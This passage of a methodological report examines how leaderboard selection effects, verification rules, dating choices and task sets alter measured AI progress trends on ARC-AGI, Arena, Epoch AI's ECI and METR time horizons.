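The developer must publish the full solution, not just the model's weights, and make it run from a single online notebook in under 12 hours. The foundation reviews the code, swaps in its semi-private tasks and runs the notebook itself. The foundation accepts the new score if it is close enough to the system's score on the public tasks.

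| Test | Set expected to give the higher score | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

Anyone can tune a system to the public tasks, so a much higher score on them than on the semi-private tasks suggests that the system has learned the public tasks rather than a general skill. A system that scored 60% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 40% on the semi-private ones would fail this comparison.

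The 3-point margin for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict for systems in the middle of the scale. If each set has 120 tasks and a system can solve about half of such tasks, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of up to 6.5 points from the choice of tasks alone, so the system could easily exceed the margin by chance. The 15-point margin for ARC-AGI-3 is lenient at the bottom of the scale, where a system could pass with 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones. This does little harm, because the verified leaderboard uses the semi-private score.

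The foundation can also remove a verified score and bar the developer from future tests if it concludes that the developer targeted its hidden tasks or otherwise manipulated a result. A dataset that copied the score would then contain a record that its source had withdrawn.

### The best of several variants

Even an independent tester can produce a misleading score if the developer chooses which result to publish. Suppose a developer submits N variants of equal ability, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will on average exceed the true one by

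expected excess = σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For large N, m(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column below assumes an error of 5 points.

| Variants | m(N) | √(2 ln N) | Expected excess if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 7.7 |
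| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 16.2 |

The approximation is 28% too high at 27 variants and 15% too high at 1,000, so the exact values are better for realistic numbers of variants. Most of the excess in the score comes from the first few variants. In this example, going from one variant to 27 adds 10 points, but doubling to 54 adds only about 1.4 more. The practice therefore distorts a trend mainly when developers first adopt it, and much less if they later expand it.

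Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which reduces how much selecting the best variant inflates the score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a lead must be before selection is no longer a plausible explanation. Across the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

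Many small leads are too uncertain to count, even without selection. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models, and found statistical support for the higher-ranked model's lead in only three.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

The 27 variants in these examples come from a dispute about Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers in "battles". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that companies were testing in private, the researchers also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model which company had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete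 on Arena.

Arena converts visitors' votes into scores, and a 10-point lead means that visitors should prefer the higher-scoring model about 51.4% of the time. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. Their paper's summary of findings gives a larger effect, about 100 points from 10 variants. By the formula above, the variants' scores would have a standard deviation of about 27 points in the first case and about 65 in the second.

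They also ran an experiment on the live site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models scored between those.

Arena replied that the standard deviation in the simulation was arbitrary, and that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. The second point is correct, because a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce when each score has an error margin of roughly 20 points. But selection is still a concern, because a developer that can choose between two scores will choose the higher one, even if the difference is due to chance.

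In Arena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the paper, gives this gain as proportional to √(log M / n), where M is the number of variants and n is the number of votes, so four times as many votes would halve it.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates a gain of 45 points from 27 variants, which agrees with Arena's estimate of 11 points once the number of votes is taken into account. The 45-point estimate uses data with a median of only 163 battles per model, which implies an error of about 22 points per score. With 3,000 votes, the error would fall to about 5 points and the gain from 50 variants would be about 12.

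Arena also argues that its critics combined two different effects. If variants differ in quality, picking the highest score usually picks a better model, and Arena considers that a legitimate use of a benchmark. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. The expected gain then has two parts:

gain from quality = m(N) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

gain from luck = m(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

If a developer tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation (τ) of 27 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 5, the developer gains about 53 points from quality and 2 from luck. Fresh votes after the release would remove only the 2 points from luck. Singh and colleagues can therefore be right that private testing raises scores substantially, and Arena can also be right that luck accounts for little of the increase.

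The larger part may still reflect what Arena's visitors like rather than general ability. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that the Arena-based test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ.

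The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It added that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that companies could still test dozens of models and hide the scores of all but the best.

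### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Selection is a separate problem from testing a version that the public never receives. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick credited an "experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417, as Willison recorded. The downloadable weights were for a different version. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer that tested 27 private variants then published a model that ranked second.

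Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena, then called LMArena, that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was "customized" to suit human preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena then tested the released version, which ranked well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AINews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

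In Meta's defence, the listed model's full name included the word "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. The score was a real measurement of that model, but entering it under the name and release date of the downloadable Maverick would make open-weight models look much closer to the frontier in April 2025 than they were.

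More votes would have made the tested model's score more precise, but the score still would not have applied to a different model. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview also need separate rows, however accurately each was measured.

### Arena's current identity rule

Arena now requires written confirmation that an early model is identical to the one the developer will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows Arena to relist the model only after testing it through downloadable weights, a public API or a public service.

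The rule relies partly on the developer's word, so the votes Arena collects after release are an important check. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current rule drops the 10-model threshold but requires only "enough" new votes. For a trend dataset, the safest choice is to wait until Arena removes the preliminary label.

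The same model weights can be run with different settings. In April 2026, Arena still let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. The newer text no longer includes that permission, so a developer has one fewer way to make a model behave differently on Arena than it does for customers.

Scores can also change after a release. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards on 12 July 2026, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog doesn't give a reason. It also records that in August, Arena replaced two image models' scores with scores obtained through the developer's own service instead of another company's. A dataset that had copied the earlier scores would no longer match Arena, so it needs to record the date it copied each score.

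### What Epoch AI counts as state of the art

For its database of AI models, Epoch AI has to decide when a claim to be the best deserves recognition. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* calls a model state of the art if there is good reason to believe it was the best at the time for a task of genuine interest. The usual evidence is the top score on a recognised benchmark, which must meet at least one of these conditions:

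- It has at least 100 citations in other research.
- It has at least 10 submissions in total, from three or more research groups.
- It is a key result of a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

These conditions make it harder for a developer to invent an obscure test and declare its own model the winner. They do not require an independent run, so a developer's own score on an established benchmark can qualify. Epoch AI's staff can also accept other convincing evidence, as they did for GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model whose developers had compared it with rivals on a weather database rather than a formal benchmark.

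A model can earn the database's "notable" label through state-of-the-art performance or in other ways, such as heavy use, high training cost or many citations. Epoch AI's detailed documentation, in *Inclusion* and *Records*, gives different thresholds for citations and for the separate "frontier" label than the page that introduces the database.

| Label | Detailed documentation | Introductory page |
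|---|---|---|
| Notable because of citations | Over 5,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Frontier | Top 5 by training computation at release | Top 10 by training computation at release |

The introductory page may be out of date. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says Epoch "clarified" the frontier criterion on 2 May 2025, but does not give the old and new wording or mention a change to the citation threshold.

As with other eligibility rules, using either frontier definition throughout need not affect the measured growth rate, but mixing them does. Suppose training computation grows fourfold a year, the tenth-largest model always uses half as much as the fifth-largest, and an analyst charts the smallest model that qualifies as frontier. If the analyst uses the top-10 rule in the first year of a four-year series and the top-5 rule in the last, the chart shows nine doublings instead of the real eight, and fourfold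 annual growth appears to be about 4.8-fold.

Citations accumulate, so a model can miss the citation threshold in one download of the database and meet it in a later one, even if Epoch AI doesn't change the threshold. A model from 2015 has had more than a decade to reach 5,000 citations, while one from 2026 has had months. Recent models can still qualify through their cost or performance, but an analyst who wants to reproduce an old chart needs the labels from when the chart was made as well as the written rule.

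## What happens to the trend when the rules are varied

Epoch AI ran the broadest test of how data rules affect a measured trend in April 2026, when it asked whether AI progress had sped up. It took four measures of ability, prepared the data for each in four ways, and fitted eight curves to every version. Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two for the study, one from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

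### Four ways of preparing the data

| Preparation | What goes into the fit | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Models that beat every earlier model | Weak models pulling the line down |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants counting as separate records |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, entered once for each day | Busy periods getting extra weight |
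| Daily interpolation | The same, but with a straight line from each record to the next | Frequent releases looking like faster progress |

Epoch AI and METR had used the first preparation in earlier analyses. It is sensitive to near-ties. In Epoch AI's list of ECI scores, GPT-5 Pro counts as a record because it scores 150.3 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, although the 90% interval for GPT-5 Pro (148.9 to 152.5) includes GPT-5's score.

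Epoch AI's high-level conclusions held in all four versions. However, three of the versions start from the same records, and the two daily ones only change how much weight each record carries. Only the named releases version changes which models enter the fit. None of the four changes a model's date, the access rule or the amount of computation allowed.

### Eight curves tested on later data

In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are quantities that the fit estimates.

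| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a single breakpoint |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

For METR's horizon, a single line already means a constant doubling time, and most of the other formulas describe a shrinking one. Epoch AI constrained several of these formulas so that they could not bend downwards, so a slowdown could show up mainly in the reasoning split and the piecewise line.

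A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison until it ran out of data. It mainly compared the curves by the size of their errors over the six months after each cut-off, a period it had chosen in advance.

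Epoch AI also checked whether the top-ranked curve came first only because of a few models. It removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and ranked the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the top curve in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

### Three measures that sped up and one that did not

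The ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress from 2023 onward was faster than a single line would give. Across these three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. The trend for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact rate.

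On WeirdML, a single line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The other possibility is that WeirdML, with only about a year of results from before reasoning models, has too little data to detect a real change.

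Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and progress in other subjects may have been slower. But software can score WeirdML automatically too, so ease of checking cannot by itself explain the different result. The limit on attempts and tools is a more likely explanation, and a tracker could test it by running the same models on WeirdML with a looser limit.

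### Reasoning models as a separate series

Epoch AI's figures of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models come from two separate lists of records. The non-reasoning list has ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Five of the ten came out after OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, and none of those five would be a record on a single list of all models, because each scored below a reasoning model that was already public.

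Splitting the models by type is therefore an eligibility choice that affects how large the speed-up looks. The table compares the pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, with four estimates of the earlier pace. Each estimate is the slope of a least-squares line through records in Epoch AI's published data. The last two rows use an older version of the index that still included models from before 2023, and they leave out records below 100 points.

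| Records used for the earlier pace | Points per year | Speed-up to 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 2.2 times |
| All models, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 6 times |
| All models, December 2021 to February 2024 | 9.0 | 1.6 times |
| Released models only, January 2022 to February 2024 | 8.3 | 1.7 times |

The second estimate is so low because it starts with GPT-4, which few models clearly surpassed for over a year. The last two include the large gains made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The starting date matters far more than whether unreleased models are excluded, which makes little difference because GPT-3.5 already scored higher than Google's unreleased PaLM.

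The evidence supports a speed-up. All four estimates of the earlier pace are below 14 points a year, and separate lines predicted later scores better than a single line did. But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which models are compared.

The split also does not show that reasoning at length caused the change. Non-reasoning models improved faster too, from 2.3 points a year over the first five records to 9.5 over the last five, though this is weak evidence because each rate rests on only five scores with error margins of several points. Epoch AI itself cautions that the "reasoning" label covers several changes that arrived within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation at test time.

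Epoch AI had earlier looked for a break in the overall ECI frontier instead of sorting models by type. It found a 90% acceleration in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon that October. A dating error may have made the ECI break look too early. The underlying data list only one Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.3 and dated 24 May 2024. That score closely matches the September version of the model, not the May one, so the entry appears to combine the later score with the earlier date. Placing a high score four months early, just after the estimated break, would make the estimated break earlier.

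### One developer at a time

The date of the acceleration also depends on which companies' models are counted. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the ECI frontier by company. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and took over the frontier, so the industry's trend became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

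Epoch AI's scores support the later date for Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year, about 1.7 times as fast. All of these models are public, so the acceleration does not depend on counting internal results.

nostalgebraist asks whether the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is simply the earlier jump in reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). A trend line cannot choose between these explanations, because both predict a steeper slope from late 2025.

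The shape of the fitted line also affects the estimated trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart of Anthropic's models with a one-off jump at the Mythos models. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier slope, or 1.69 times if the faster trend began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. METR's estimate without a jump was 1.9. Allowing for the jump removes roughly a quarter to a third of the estimated speed-up, though dprkay notes that the error bars are very wide.

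### METR's doubling times by period, tasks and models

METR's headline doubling time was about seven months in March 2025, about four months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026. The first figure covers models since 2019 and the second covers models since 2023, so the drop between them does not show that progress sped up between the two publications. METR's January update gives enough detail to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the tasks.

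| Models released | Old set of 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old scores for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If the old tasks are used throughout, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the measured rate 1.8 times as fast. Switching to the new tasks for the models since 2024 makes it another 1.2 times as fast. The change of start date therefore accounts for about three quarters of the fall from 196 days to 89, on a log scale.

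The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues also used new, harder tasks. The drop from seven months to four to 3.6 therefore cannot establish a steady acceleration. A fair comparison would use the same tasks and starting year for each update.

METR also fitted its line to different sets of models, with 17 record models for the old tasks and 11 for the new ones. An analyst can remove this difference by using only models with both scores. In METR's comparison, six such models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, each had a longer horizon than the one before under both sets of tasks. A least-squares line through these six has a doubling time of 172 days with the old scores and 137 with the new ones, a fall of 20%. METR's own doubling time fell by 21%, so nearly all of the change comes from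 the new scores.

The testing software could explain part of the change in scores, because METR switched at the same time from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. A line through the five gives a doubling time of 122 days in Vivaria and 105 in Inspect. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. On the new tasks, the three models METR tested had nearly the same horizons in both systems, and METR attributes only a small share of its revisions to the software.

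### Which models and curves METR uses

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) confirms that METR fits its trend lines only to record results. In January, METR also did not re-estimate some models that were far from the frontier at release. Omitting weak models cannot change a line fitted only to records. METR's limited testing capacity is a bigger concern than this rule because it could lead METR to omit a strong model, which can change the line.

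*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR mainly adds models it expects to push the frontier. It argues that steady growth then follows almost automatically from the logistic curve that converts success rates into horizons. The curve turns small gains in success rate into large gains in horizon, but it does not involve dates, so it cannot make those gains occur at regular intervals.

The shape of the trend is less certain. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the January 2026 data and finds that they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. In Epoch AI's forecasting test, several accelerating curves similarly performed close to the best one. Rules that barely affect the historical rate could still change a forecast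 if they make a different curve fit best.

### Errors in task lengths

In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR estimated that 80% of the individual human task times behind its horizons are within about a factor of three of the true value. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because a task can rank among the longest partly because its time was overestimated. To estimate the effect of timing errors, METR added artificial noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

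This correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, with great uncertainty. It had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. Adding Opus 4.6 to the line through the six models above gives a doubling time of 132 days with the original horizon and 137 days with the corrected one. The 36% fall therefore lengthens the doubling time by only about 4%, even though the newest record has high leverage.

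ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation, including failed human attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

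The two results are compatible because an equal proportional error in every horizon leaves the slope unchanged, although an error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people. Those people would finish sooner, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

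### How the effects compare in size

The table lists these results with the effects of access, dates and computation from earlier sections. A factor above 1 means the change makes measured progress faster. The factors cover different measures and periods, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Change | Measure | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Start in 2024 instead of 2019 | METR's horizon, old tasks | 1.8 |
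| Date o3 by its announcement | METR's horizon, May 2024 to o3 | 1.3 |
| Use the new tasks | METR's horizon since 2023 | 1.3 |
| Use public release dates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 | METR's horizon, 2019 to o3 | 1.2 |
| Admit internal models | Anthropic's recent acceleration | 1.1 |
| Vary the human task times | METR's horizon | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Date o3 by its announcement | ECI, reasoning models | 0.9 |
| Hold the cost of a test fixed | GPQA Diamond | 0.5 |

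Dating o3 by its announcement speeds up one trend and slows the other. In METR's short series, o3 is the last record, so an earlier date squeezes the same gain into less time. In the ECI series it is near the beginning, so an earlier date raises the start of the line and lowers the slope from 14.2 points a year to 13.1. (The ECI calculation uses the released model's score for both dates, although the preview was a different model.)

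Holding costs fixed has the largest effect of any access, date or compute rule in the table. The effect was much smaller on mathematics and software benchmarks, so it may not carry over to METR's horizon or the ECI.

None of these reanalyses draws either trend twice, once with every model dated by announcement and once by public release. None sets a common budget for test-time compute, uses the same scaffold for all models, or removes developers' self-reported scores from the ECI. The budget and scaffold tests would require new runs, and some of the older models are no longer available. Changing the dates would take much less work, because an analyst would need only a second date for each model and a new line through the resulting records.
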